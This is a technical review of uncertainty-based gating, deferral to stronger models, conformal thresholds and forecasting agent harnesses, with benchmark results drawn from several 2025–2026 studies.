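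| Source of doubt | Sign the harness can look for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Answers agree under one reading of the request but differ between readings | Ask the user |
| Missing fact | The agent can name a document or figure that would settle the matter | Search |
| Unreliable tool | Repeated calls, or a second tool, give different results | Repeat or cross-check |
| Unknowable now | No source that exists today could settle it | Abstain, or give the historical frequency |

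Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, show what can happen when the response doesn't fit. In their system, HASSUM, a coordinating agent hands subtasks to worker agents. For each worker's answer, the system draws four more samples and computes two scores. Semantic entropy rises when the samples differ in meaning, and semantic density is high when numerical representations of the samples lie close together. The coordinator accepts an answer if density is at least 0.8 and entropy is at most 1.1. Otherwise it can reword the prompt, switch to another worker or consult several at once, until an answer passes or the rounds run out.

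| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Responding safely to disguised harmful requests | 25% | 61% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 19% | 41% |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions with unstated steps | 70% | 78% |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 47% | 55% |
| MuSR | Long deductions | 73% | 74% |
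| MMLU-Pro Law | Multiple-choice law questions | 56% | 55% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 96% | 93% |
| MuSiQue | Combining facts from several sources | 55% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from several sources | 68% | 54% |

The gate helped most where workers gave vague or wavering answers, which asking again can fix. It hurt results on the two benchmarks that require combining facts. Errors there mostly came from wrong evidence or faulty reasoning, and further rounds tended to repeat the same reasoning. They corrected few wrong answers and overturned many right ones. The researchers ran most configurations only once, on 100 to 500 questions, so the small differences in the table mean little, but a 14-point fall on 500 questions is unlikely to be chance.

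A single score did worse than no gate. Cognizant's *Building More Reliable Multi-Agent Systems with Semantic Uncertainty* (2026), from the company whose AI lab took part in the research, gives the StrategyQA results as 78% with both scores, 70% with neither, 66% with density alone and 64% with entropy alone. On one question, which depended on who founded the University of Pittsburgh, the worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon, and each score alone missed the mistake. With entropy alone, the answer passed immediately because the samples agreed well enough. With density alone, the first answer scored 0.65 and failed, so the coordinator asked the same worker a simpler version of the question. The second answer rested on the same mistake but scored 0.803, and the coordinator accepted it.

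The entropy limit is also quite loose. The five explanations of falling revenue used earlier to illustrate semantic entropy would pass with an entropy of 0.95, even though they gave three different causes. Limits also don't carry over between models. When Knowlton and colleagues replaced the small workers with GPT-5.4, mean entropy fell from 0.95 to 0.06, so the same thresholds would rarely catch anything.

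### When another search is worth paying for

For a missing fact, the harness has to decide how long to keep looking. Information has value only if it might change what the harness does. The value of a search is the expected payoff of the best choice after seeing the result, minus the payoff of the best choice now:

value = Σ P(r) × max U(a | r) − max U(a),

where r is a possible result, P(r) is its probability, and U is the expected payoff of an action a, such as releasing or dropping the claim. The harness should search if this exceeds the cost of searching.

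Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being right and no reviewer is available. Releasing it would lose $5 on average, so without more evidence the harness should drop it and get $0. A search has a 60% chance of finding support, which would raise the probability to 90%, and a 40% chance of finding none, which would lower it to 40%. At 90%, releasing the claim would gain $5 on average, and at 40% the harness would still drop it. The search is therefore worth 0.6 × $5 = $3.

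If the perfect $4 reviewer is available, the same search is worth nothing. Before the search, when the probability is 70%, review earns $3. Review would still be at least as good as the alternatives after either result, so the search could not improve the harness's choice. A search about a fair coin is also worthless because every result leaves the probability at 50%.

The builder can estimate the possible results of the next search from logs of how far earlier searches moved the probability on similar questions. If the last few searches hardly moved it, the harness should usually stop. Because this rule covers only the next search, it can stop the harness too early when two documents would settle a question together but neither would alone.

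Developers can also use the logs to check the agent's calibration. In the example, the agent's probability after the search averages 70% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%), the same as before it. This holds for any calibrated agent, because if it could expect the evidence to raise its probability, the probability should have been higher already. If confidence tends to rise with each search, either the early figures are too low or the later ones are too high. With language models, it is more likely that the later ones are too high.

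*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that triggers extra thinking when confidence is low. At each step, the agent writes an action, a confidence score and a short explanation of its doubts, and all three stay in its memory. If the score is below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1, the harness discards the action and prompts the agent three times in parallel to address those doubts. It then scores each proposed action by adding the confidence of the responses that chose it and dividing by three. If two responses choose one action at 0.9 and 0.7 and the third chooses another at 0.95, the first action wins by 0.53 to 0.32. If the winning score is still below the threshold, the agent tries again after reading its full history, which it normally sees only in part.

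The system raised success from 63.6% to 74.3% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 29.3% to 42.9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A baseline that asked the agent to validate its actions without using its stated doubts reached 66.4% and 33.4%. Zhang and colleagues state that the system corrected 14.3% of the original agent's failures and lost 3.6% of its successes. Those figures match the net gain of 10.7 points on ALFWorld only if they are shares of all tasks. That would mean the system corrected about 39% of failures and lost about 6% of successes.

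Reflection also raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, as the agent's reflections came to justify a bad plan. On ALFWorld, the calibration error of the last step's confidence was 0.109 when the agent only kept its doubts in memory and 0.174 when it also reflected on them. A gate that uses confidence scores produced after reflection therefore needs a calibration fitted to those scores. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 improved success only slightly and required much more computation, because the agent began to re-examine trivial steps.

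The researchers also tried the method on 100 open-ended research tasks, where no program could check the reports. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the score rose from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the reports, so the 1.35-point gain is weak evidence that they were more accurate.

### Deferring single steps to a stronger model

A harness can pass a doubtful step to a better model instead of asking the same model to think again. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small, cheap model for most steps and a large, expensive one for the rest. The small model reasons and proposes an action, and the harness averages the negative log-probabilities of the action's tokens. This is the token-probability score from earlier, on a scale where higher means less certain. If the score exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and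 chooses the action instead.

The researchers measured uncertainty on the action because it was more informative there than in the reasoning before it. They had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as correct or incorrect. They then compared three token-based scores, which separated correct from incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 when computed on the action and 0.60 to 0.68 when computed on the reasoning.

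Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold to fit a budget. They ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and chose the threshold that would have called the large model five times per task on average. This method needs no labels, so it can be used without an answer key, but it doesn't ensure that the deferred steps are the ones where calling the large model is worthwhile.

On 400 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time alone and 80.8% when it could defer uncertain steps to GPT-5.2, which took over about 15% of steps. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded 78.3% of the time. The combination cost about $16, compared with $9 for Qwen3-80B alone and about $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. Deferring random steps at the same average rate reached 77.0%, so most of the gain came from giving some steps to a stronger model, and choosing those steps by uncertainty added about 4 points. On MiniGrid, a set of simple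 grid puzzles, the combination did worse than GPT-5.2 alone, succeeding 95.0% of the time compared with 99.0%.

On ALFWorld, most deferrals came late in the run. In failing runs, the small model became less certain as it got further off course, so the large model often took over after much of the damage was done and with few steps left. A lower threshold early in the run might help, but the researchers did not test one.

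### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A cost-based threshold depends on accurate probabilities, and a calibration fitted to 100 labels can be off by several percentage points. Two related methods choose the threshold directly from the labelled outputs, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the scores being calibrated.

Conformal risk control applies when raising the threshold can only reduce the harm. For each labelled output i, let the loss ℓᵢ(λ) be 1 if a gate with threshold λ would release the output and it is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The builder picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

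(Σ ℓᵢ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled outputs and α is the acceptable risk. The added 1 allows for the worst case, that the next output is a wrong release. With 99 labelled outputs and α = 10%, the gate may make at most nine wrong releases among them. The chance that the next output is both released and wrong is then at most 10%, averaged over the samples the builder might have drawn.

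This rule bounds the share of all outputs that are both released and wrong. That is easy to confuse with selective risk, which is the share of released outputs that are wrong. If a gate released only 20 of the 99 outputs and nine of those were wrong, it would satisfy the rule but have a selective risk of 45%. The same approach can filter out doubtful claims in a long report if it is applied to each claim separately.

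Learn Then Test, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2021, can control selective risk and other quantities that may go up and down as the threshold increases. The builder lists possible thresholds before looking at the labels, then computes a p-value for each, which is the probability of getting results at least this good if the gate broke the limit. The method keeps only thresholds with very small p-values. To account for testing many thresholds, the simplest version sets the cutoff at δ, the permitted chance of a mistake, divided by the number of thresholds. The builder can choose any threshold that remains, and it will meet the limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

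This method needs many labels. Suppose the builder wants at least 90% of released outputs to be right, sets δ at 10% and tests 20 thresholds. A threshold then passes only if its p-value is at most 0.005. If the gate released n labelled outputs and all were right, the p-value is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 0.005 at n = 51. With one error, n must be at least 72. A builder who fixed a single threshold in advance would need only 22 releases without an error, so testing fewer thresholds reduces the number of labels needed.

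*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) applied this method to an agent with two thresholds. A probe reads a small model's activations and ends its reasoning once the action the model would take has stopped changing. The harness then passes the step to a larger model if the action's token-based uncertainty is too high. Stopping early saves computation and may also keep the uncertainty score useful. On arithmetic problems that the small model got wrong, longer reasoning made it more confident in the wrong answer, which would have prevented deferral.

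In one test, the researchers tried 45 pairs of thresholds on 154 programming problems. They required a success rate above 69% and deferral on less than 70% of problems, with δ at 10%, so each p-value had to be below 0.10/45 = 0.0022. The chosen pair solved 123 problems and passed with a p-value of 0.0018. The small model with full reasoning and no deferral solved 119 and failed with a p-value of 0.013.

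The guarantee does not make the chosen gate more accurate than the alternatives. Over 50 random splits of the problems, the selected thresholds averaged 71.4% on held-out problems and the small model alone averaged 71.9%. The thresholds reduced the small model's reasoning from 1,183 tokens per problem to 422, though the larger model also handled 35% of the problems. On HotpotQA, the gate used 742 tokens per question, compared with 1,312 for deferral with full reasoning. Both met the required success rate, but that rate was only 22%, which is too low to justify releasing an answer unchecked.

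If no pair passes, Farzaneh and Simeone fall back on the small model without deferral. This keeps use of the larger model within budget but may miss the required success rate. A harness for client reports should instead send everything for review until a threshold passes.

### Why dependent steps strain the guarantee

Conformal risk control assumes that the labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Farzaneh and Simeone make the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Steps within a run satisfy neither assumption, because they depend on each other. A hundred runs of 20 steps contain far less information than 2,000 independent outputs, so a test that treated the steps as independent would certify thresholds it should reject.

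Farzaneh and Simeone use the usual remedy, which is to treat each whole run as one observation. The guarantee then covers the average result across runs, but not any particular step. Runs can also depend on each other. Ten forecasts of Bitcoin's price in the same month will tend to be right or wrong together, so they count for much less than ten independent observations.

Using a gate during a run changes its own later inputs, because deferring a step leads to a different next step. Farzaneh and Simeone therefore evaluated every pair of thresholds with the gate switched on, but *ReDAct* set its threshold using runs without deferral. Piatrashyn and colleagues acknowledge that this shifts the uncertainty scores, so the actual number of deferrals differs slightly from the target.

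Running the agent with every candidate threshold is practical only when a program grades the results. On HotpotQA, testing 20 pairs of thresholds on about 188 calibration questions takes some 3,750 graded runs, far more than experts could label. A builder who relies on experts can avoid most of this labeling by applying the gate only to finished outputs. The threshold then doesn't affect what the agent produces, so one set of labels works for every candidate.

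### Commitment on questions nobody can answer yet

All these gates sit outside the model. The clearest reason for putting them there comes from Aggarwal's experiments on unpredictable questions, in which commitment (choosing to answer) rose from 6.5% to 54.0% as the prompt showed more data. The main test used 40 questions about whether an asset's price would rise, all dated after the models' training data ended. The price rose in half of them. Adding two past prices to the bare question raised commitment to 14.8%. Adding a full panel of indicators for a different asset instead lowered it to 3.5%, so the models did discount plainly irrelevant data.

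In a test on 24 events, Aggarwal replaced every figure in the panel with values from another date for the same asset, adjusted to be consistent with each other. The models did not detect this false but plausible data and committed about as often as with the genuine panel. Commitment was 12 to 13 points lower in the "no panel" condition, but that condition still included a shorter panel with the price, its recent change and two indicators. When seven of the models were given panels with zero, two, four and seven indicators, they committed in 0%, 5.4%, 32.1% and 50.0% of cases, respectively.

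The averages hide large differences between models. The three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the effect in the fabrication test, rising from 1.4% with the short panel to 40.3% with either full panel. Three others answered almost every time, whatever they saw. Four never committed, though one of these mostly produced output the scoring program could not read. Builders should test the model in their harness before assuming it has this weakness.

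The models could tell which questions were unanswerable. They were right 99.9% of the time on questions that the panel did answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. When told to classify each question before acting, they labelled 90% of the price questions that came with the full panel as unpredictable. They then answered only 0.4% of the questions they had labelled that way, counting both bare questions and those with the full panel. This instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

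A rule in code can use a model's estimate of its own performance. In a test of six open-weight models, Aggarwal asked each model for its predictive edge, meaning how far it thought it could beat chance. A threshold on that number separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 83.7% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for the models' own choices. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because it uses the best threshold found on the same data and counts every web search as an error by the model. Excluding the searches raises the models' figure to 73.9%. Even so, having the model classify the question and code enforce the result looks like a simple and sensible first gate.

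The alternative is to train the restraint into the model. Aggarwal fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, after which it no longer committed to an answer on any of the original 40 questions. But the result depended on the prompt format. When the format left no room for reasoning, some trained models called the search tool instead of declining. One model trained on slightly less data gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions. A rule in code applies in every format, although the number it uses may still change with the prompt.

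No gate can repair a misleading score. On the price questions with a full panel, the models' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.346, so they tended to be higher for assets that then fell. When models gave a 55–65% chance of a rise, the price rose 35% of the time, and when they gave 35–45%, it rose 67% of the time. Reversing the scores would be risky, even though it would have looked excellent on these cases. The models were mostly extrapolating recent price movements, and the pattern may only mean that prices happened to turn during the period tested. It is safer to decline such questions or report the historical frequency.

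A gate based only on the agent's confidence will also miss errors made with high confidence. The worker that named the wrong founder was consistent enough to pass. A model given a fabricated panel could answer a question about its contents correctly and with full confidence, even though the figures were false. To catch these errors, the harness has to check the source of the data, for instance by fetching the price again from the exchange.

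## Forecasting agents that act on their probabilities

Forecasting is the easiest of the three cases to calibrate, because every well-written question eventually has an outcome. But the harness has to act before that outcome arrives. It usually fixes the question first, then finds a base rate or market price, searches up to a fixed date, records the agent's belief as it changes, repeats the run several times, combines the forecasts and recalibrates the result. It then publishes the forecast, bets on it, keeps searching or schedules a revision.

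### The question and its starting probability

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions such as whether the food company Campbell's would report adjusted earnings above $0.39 per share in its next quarterly release. The rules name the source of the figure, require rounding to the nearest cent, and count a release more than 45 days late as a No. These details matter because one published average of analysts' estimates was exactly $0.39, and earnings that matched it would resolve the question to No. In another case, an agent gave Airbnb's stock a 98% chance of reaching $188 in a certain week because it had found a reported high of $189.33. It then learned that only prices after the prediction market's creation counted, and cut its forecast in stages to 45%. The question resolved to No. A harness can avoid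 some of these errors by having the agent restate the resolution rules before it searches.

The starting probability should come from outside the agent where possible. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, calculated base rates for types of question on ForecastBench, a benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks. A stock price ended higher in 58% of cases, a swimmer kept a world record in 99%, and conflict events in a region rose tenfold in almost none. ForecastBench also takes questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. For these questions, the market price is the natural starting point, because a contract that pays $1 and costs $0.60 implies a probability of about 60%.

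A model that sees a market price can produce a less accurate forecast than the price itself. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 76 market questions, using Brier scores, where lower is better. The price alone scored 0.096, while a model that saw the price but could not search scored 0.103. With search but no price, the agent scored 0.085, and with both it scored 0.075. The harness should store the price and the agent's forecast separately so that the builder can later check whether the agent improved on the price.

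### Searching and recording a belief

Search helps more when the agent can choose each query after reading the previous results. In Alur and colleagues' tests on 498 ForecastBench questions, the Brier score was 0.123 without search, 0.117 when the model wrote three queries in advance, and 0.114 when it could follow up on what it found. On 64 live market questions, their system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than always answering 50%.

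As a search goes on, old results accumulate in the model's context and make the evidence harder to weigh. Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), addresses this with a belief state, a fixed-format record of the agent's current probability, evidence and open questions that is updated at every step. In a single call, the model reads the history, writes a new belief state, gives a reason for any change in the probability, and chooses the next action, such as a search or a data lookup. The harness performs the action and adds the result to the history. The loop ends when the agent submits a forecast or reaches ten steps.

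Murphy tested BLF on 400 pairs of questions and forecast dates from ForecastBench. Half the pairs used market questions and half used "dataset" questions about series such as stock prices and economic statistics. Murphy scored the forecasts with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)), which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 50%. The baseline submitted the market price or the base rate without using a language model.

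| | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price or base rate | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Gain | 2.3 (not significant) | 4.5 | 3.4 |

The overall gain of 3.4 points was statistically significant, but most of the evidence for it comes from the dataset questions, where the Brier score fell from about 0.174 to 0.139. The results do not show that BLF beats market prices. They also come from a backtest, and Murphy has not yet tested the system on live questions.

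A separate experiment compared agents with and without the belief state, averaging five trials per question.

| Model | Market score without belief state | Change in market score | Change overall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | +5.3 | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1 | +4.1 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) |

Without a belief state, all three models scored below 81.5 on market questions, which was the score of the market price given in their prompts. The belief state lifted the two Gemini models above that score but did not help GPT-5.4. Murphy does not know why, but with the belief state, the standard deviation between trials on the same market question fell from about 10 percentage points to 3 for the Gemini models and rose slightly for GPT-5.4. Perhaps writing down a probability at every step kept the Gemini models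 close to the price unless they found a good reason to move away from it.

The belief state also gives the harness a forecast to use when a run fails. In earlier experiments with another model, Kimi K2.5, the agent submitted a forecast on 6% of market questions without a belief state and 82% with one. Failed runs without a belief state counted as 50%, while those with one could use the last recorded probability. Murphy left these results out because they mixed the effects of better forecasting and recovery from failures.

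Chai and colleagues' DeepForecaster updates its belief state less often, when the agent finishes a line of inquiry. The agent calls a "fold" tool to record its probabilities, evidence, past searches and remaining tasks. The harness then discards the raw search results and restarts the agent with only the question and this record. New probabilities and plans replace the old ones, while evidence and search history accumulate. The fold tool lowered the Brier score of an untrained 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6, from 0.221 to 0.193 on Polymarket-Sim, a set of 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that mostly resolved within days.

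There is no sign yet that deleting the history does much harm, though it could lose evidence that matters later. Murphy tried a version of BLF that kept only the latest belief state and search result. On the 92 questions where all trials finished, it scored 2.4 points higher than the version with the full history, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.4.

Murphy also tested whether code should update the probability by Bayes' rule instead of leaving this to the model. A model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The harness then added

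α × ln((r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5))

to the log-odds, where r₁ and r₀ are the two ratings and α reduces the weight of overlapping evidence. With ratings of 8 and 4 and an α of 0.35, a forecast of 50% rises to 56%. On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier Index of 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the model's own updates and 63.1 for the starting probabilities. The arithmetic was exact, but its inputs were not true likelihoods, and the method also has no good way to tell when two articles repeat the same report.

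### Combining several trials

Runs of the same agent on the same question can produce widely different forecasts because the agent searches differently each time. If five trials give 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, their arithmetic mean is 0.79. Averaging their log-odds instead (0.41, 0.85, 1.39, 2.20 and 2.94) gives 1.56, which converts back to about 0.83. Log-odds averaging gives more weight to confident forecasts because the step from 90% to 95% is much larger in log-odds than the step from 50% to 55%. The 0.83 forecast has the better expected Brier score only if events with forecasts like these happen more than about 81% of the time.

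The arithmetic mean is the safer default. Its Brier score on a question is never worse than the average score of the individual trials, a guarantee that log-odds averaging lacks. The arithmetic mean is also less sensitive to one extreme trial. If four trials give 70% and one gives 2%, the arithmetic mean is 56% and the log-odds mean is 47%. Log-odds averaging is preferable when the trials have found different evidence that points the same way, since the arithmetic mean of partly informed forecasts tends to be too cautious. The builder can check for this excess caution on resolved questions. Murphy also prefers log-odds averaging when failed trials count as 50%, because those trials then distort a confident forecast less, but dropping failed trials is simpler.

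Either method is better than relying on one run. Murphy found that accuracy improved as the number of trials rose to five, and that using log-odds improved it slightly more. Alur and colleagues, who use ten trials, saw a sharp improvement from one trial to five and a modest one from five to 15.

Averaging can reduce accuracy when only one trial accounts for an important fact. One of Murphy's questions was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four trials did not account for the site's use of static map images, which its staff would have to replace by hand. The fifth accounted for this at its last step and cut its forecast from 65% to 28%. The mean was 57%, and the site did not make the change in time.

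The AIA Forecaster tries to keep such insights by adding a supervisor. Ten agents research the question independently, and the supervisor reads their reasoning, lists their disagreements and runs new searches to settle them. It then gives a revised forecast with a confidence rating. The harness uses the revision only if that confidence is high. Otherwise, it keeps the mean of the agents' forecasts.

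| Method on 498 ForecastBench questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen forecast | 0.118 |
| Supervisor picks one of ten forecasts | 0.119 |
| Supervisor writes a new forecast without searching | 0.117 |
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.114 |
| Supervisor searches, then revises or keeps the mean | 0.1125 |

A supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than the mean because it gave too much weight to outliers. With search, the supervisor beat the mean, but by only 0.0015. Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary tests and found it worse than simple averaging. A builder should start with the mean and add a supervisor only if it helps on the harness's own resolved questions.

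### Recalibrating the combined forecast

The AIA Forecaster's final step helped more than its supervisor did. This step multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by √3, a fixed form of Platt scaling, so a forecast of 79% becomes 91%. Applied to the mean of ten forecasts, it reduced the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues think it works because language models give probabilities too close to 50%.

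Other forecasters are overconfident. In Chai and colleagues' tests on Polymarket-Sim, when GPT-5.5 put more than 80% on one side, it was right 79% of the time, and the untrained Qwen3.6 was right 77% of the time. Pushing their forecasts further from 50% would therefore have made them worse. Forecasters may differ partly because averaging ten forecasts produces a cautious result even when each forecast is overconfident. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice to move a harness's probabilities toward or away from 50% therefore has to be based on its own resolved forecasts, after averaging.

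### Publishing, searching on, revising or betting

A harness can publish a forecast of 55% because the forecast gives a probability and doesn't assert that the event will happen. But it should publish its own forecast only if forecasts of this type have been more accurate than the base rate or the market price. Otherwise, it should publish the base rate or market price instead, as it should for the unpredictable price questions in Aggarwal's experiment.

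Resolved forecasts can show when further searching stops helping. In Chai and colleagues' Polymarket-Sim runs, the mean Brier score of one version of DeepForecaster improved from 0.177 at the first fold to 0.147 at the last, but changed little over the final quarter of the folds. Rising confidence is a poor sign of progress. Another version's average confidence on ForecastBench rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

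Forecasts also go out of date. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI would release Grok 4 just after 4 July. The market's probability of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%, so any forecast from the day before needed revising. A harness can rerun the agent on fixed dates, after scheduled announcements, and when the market price moves further than the usual spread between trials. It should keep and score every dated version, because otherwise the record will consist mainly of late forecasts, which are easier to get right.

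An agent that copies the market price will match the market's Brier score but have no reason to trade. A less accurate agent's forecasts can still contain useful information that the price lacks. Alur and colleagues tested their agent on 1,610 questions from 322 actively traded markets. The agent's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111, but a blend of the two with about one-third of the weight on the agent scored better than either, at 0.106.

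This does not show that the agent could make money, because the comparison ignores trading costs. If a contract pays $1, costs $0.55 and carries a $0.02 fee, the agent's forecast of 60% implies an expected profit of three cents. But giving the forecast one-third of the weight and the market price two-thirds lowers the probability to 56.7%, and the trade then loses about a third of a cent on average. Betting only when the agent disagrees most with the market also selects for the agent's errors, just as picking the highest of several noisy scores selects for scores that are too high. The builder should therefore fit the weights to such trades.

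A better forecast, like another search, helps a client only if it changes a decision. Suppose a manufacturer would order extra stock if the chance of a port strike exceeded 20%. Correcting a forecast from 18% to 23% would change the order, but correcting one from 5% to 12% would not, even though the correction to 12% could easily improve the Brier score more. If the client's threshold is known, the builder should also score the harness on the payoff of the resulting decisions.

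### Training on outcomes or on reasoning

A builder who can train the agent has to choose what to reward, and outcomes are the obvious choice because they measure what the client cares about. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for large-scale training on outcomes but list several obstacles. Outcomes are noisy, similar events are rare, a model may already know how older questions turned out, and it can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without reasoning well.

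Forecast scores are noisy. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 30% will score better than a forecast of 70% three times in ten. It would take about 320 independent questions of this kind before the average score difference between a forecaster who says 70% and one who says 60% exceeded its 95% margin of error.

Chai and colleagues examined 150 trajectories by leading agents on 30 live Polymarket questions, checking by hand for reasoning errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Agents picked the correct outcome about as often in trajectories with errors as in those without. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot be used to tell whether the reasoning was sound, and that rewarding outcomes will often reward luck.

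They therefore trained DeepForecaster on a rubric that ignores outcomes. A judge model, GLM-5.2, scores each segment between folds in a run, giving 0, 1 or 2 on three criteria in each of five areas: the choice of searches, the quality of evidence, the reasoning, the basis for the probability, and the accuracy of the belief state. The reward is the average score, scaled to between 0 and 1, or −1 if the judge finds a serious violation, such as an invented fact. The first stage of training taught the model to imitate runs that had passed a check for factual errors. The second stage used the rubric for reinforcement learning with either PPO or GRPO.

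| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket-Sim (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, standard harness | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3.6, fold harness | Not tested | 0.193 |
| After imitation training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| DeepForecaster, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| DeepForecaster, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Best other agent | 0.175 | 0.153 |
| Market price at the deadline | Not reported | 0.134 |

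The PPO version had a better Brier score than every other agent on both sets, including much larger models. No agent beat the market price at the submission deadline, which scored 0.134 and which Chai and colleagues call the human reference. With 126 questions, the differences between 0.134, 0.147 and 0.153 could be due to chance.

The finding about flawed trajectories also raises doubts about the rubric. If unsound reasoning predicts outcomes as well as sound reasoning does, penalising it may not improve forecasts. But the test counted only whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50%, and bad reasoning may affect how far a probability is from 50% more than which side it falls on. With only 30 questions, the test could also have missed a real difference.

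DeepForecaster's scores suggest that the rubric helps only in some settings. When the researchers trained Qwen3.6 with the same rubric and PPO in a standard harness, its ForecastBench score barely changed and its Polymarket-Sim score got worse. They did not train a version on outcomes, so the results do not show whether rubric or outcome rewards work better. Their proof that segment rewards reduce noise in training assumes that each reward equals the change in the expected final result, which can be checked only against outcomes. The sensible compromise is to use a rubric for quick feedback during training and to judge the trained agent by its Brier score on later questions.

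### Keeping later information out of backtests

In a backtest, an agent forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before a chosen date. This gives the builder thousands of labels at once, but later information can leak in. A search for "Google stock price analysis" limited to pages from before July 2024 may return an article later updated to report that the stock passed $190 in December. The model may also have learned the outcome in training. According to Lee and colleagues, both problems affected early claims that language models forecast nearly as well as the best humans.

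Murphy chose models whose stated training cutoff came before the forecast dates and added four defences against leakage from tools:

- The search engine returned only pages dated before the forecast.
- A second model read each result and removed any that mentioned later events.
- Data tools returned values only up to the forecast date.
- The harness blocked pages that might show the answer, such as the market's own page.

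A different model then audited 2,272 search results and classified 341 as containing later information. The filter had removed 320 of these, along with 577 harmless results. About 1.5% of the results that reached the agent still contained later information, and they affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, or 18%. Date limits also cannot protect against revised statistics, because an economic series downloaded today may show corrected values that nobody had at the time.

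Alur and colleagues had people check 502 search records and estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked the outcome. Their automatic detector missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found. Removing everything it flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so the leaks it caught had little effect. A builder can run the same test, but should confirm any important backtest on live questions, whose outcomes can't leak because they aren't known yet.

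### Checks and questions for a new harness

Some forecasting errors can be spotted before any event resolves. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and an event cannot be more likely to happen by March than by June. Lee and colleagues describe Paleka and colleagues' test set, which covers ten such rules, including that a reworded question should get the same answer.

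Forecasts that violate the rules of probability score worse than they need to. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, asked separately, a 55% chance that it will not. Subtracting 7.5 points from each gives 52.5% and 47.5%. This lowers the average Brier score of the two forecasts, where lower is better, by about 0.006 whether or not the bill passes. A harness can ask both versions of a question, reconcile the answers and run more trials when they differ widely. Passing this check is weak evidence of accuracy, however, since an agent that always answers 50% will pass every time.

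A new harness also needs resolved questions to calibrate on, and writing them by hand is slow. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used agents to write them in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. One agent proposed rough questions from each of 2,500 news articles and company reports, and another added exact resolution rules, which produced 14,073 questions. Other agents rated each question's quality, clarity and ease of resolution. The system kept only questions with top ratings on all three, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

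Months later, three agents looked up each outcome, and a fourth model settled any disagreement. An expert who checked 100 questions found three with no valid answer and four mistakes by this resolver, two of which were failures to cancel an invalid question. The researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the resolver was right about 95% of the time. But outside forecasters who rated 149 questions called 8% ambiguous or flawed and another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

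The questions were still good enough to compare forecasters. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved to Yes, so always answering 29% would have scored about 0.21. On a subset, breaking each question into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. Bosse and colleagues saved the research that agents had gathered before the events, so they could later test newer models on the same evidence.

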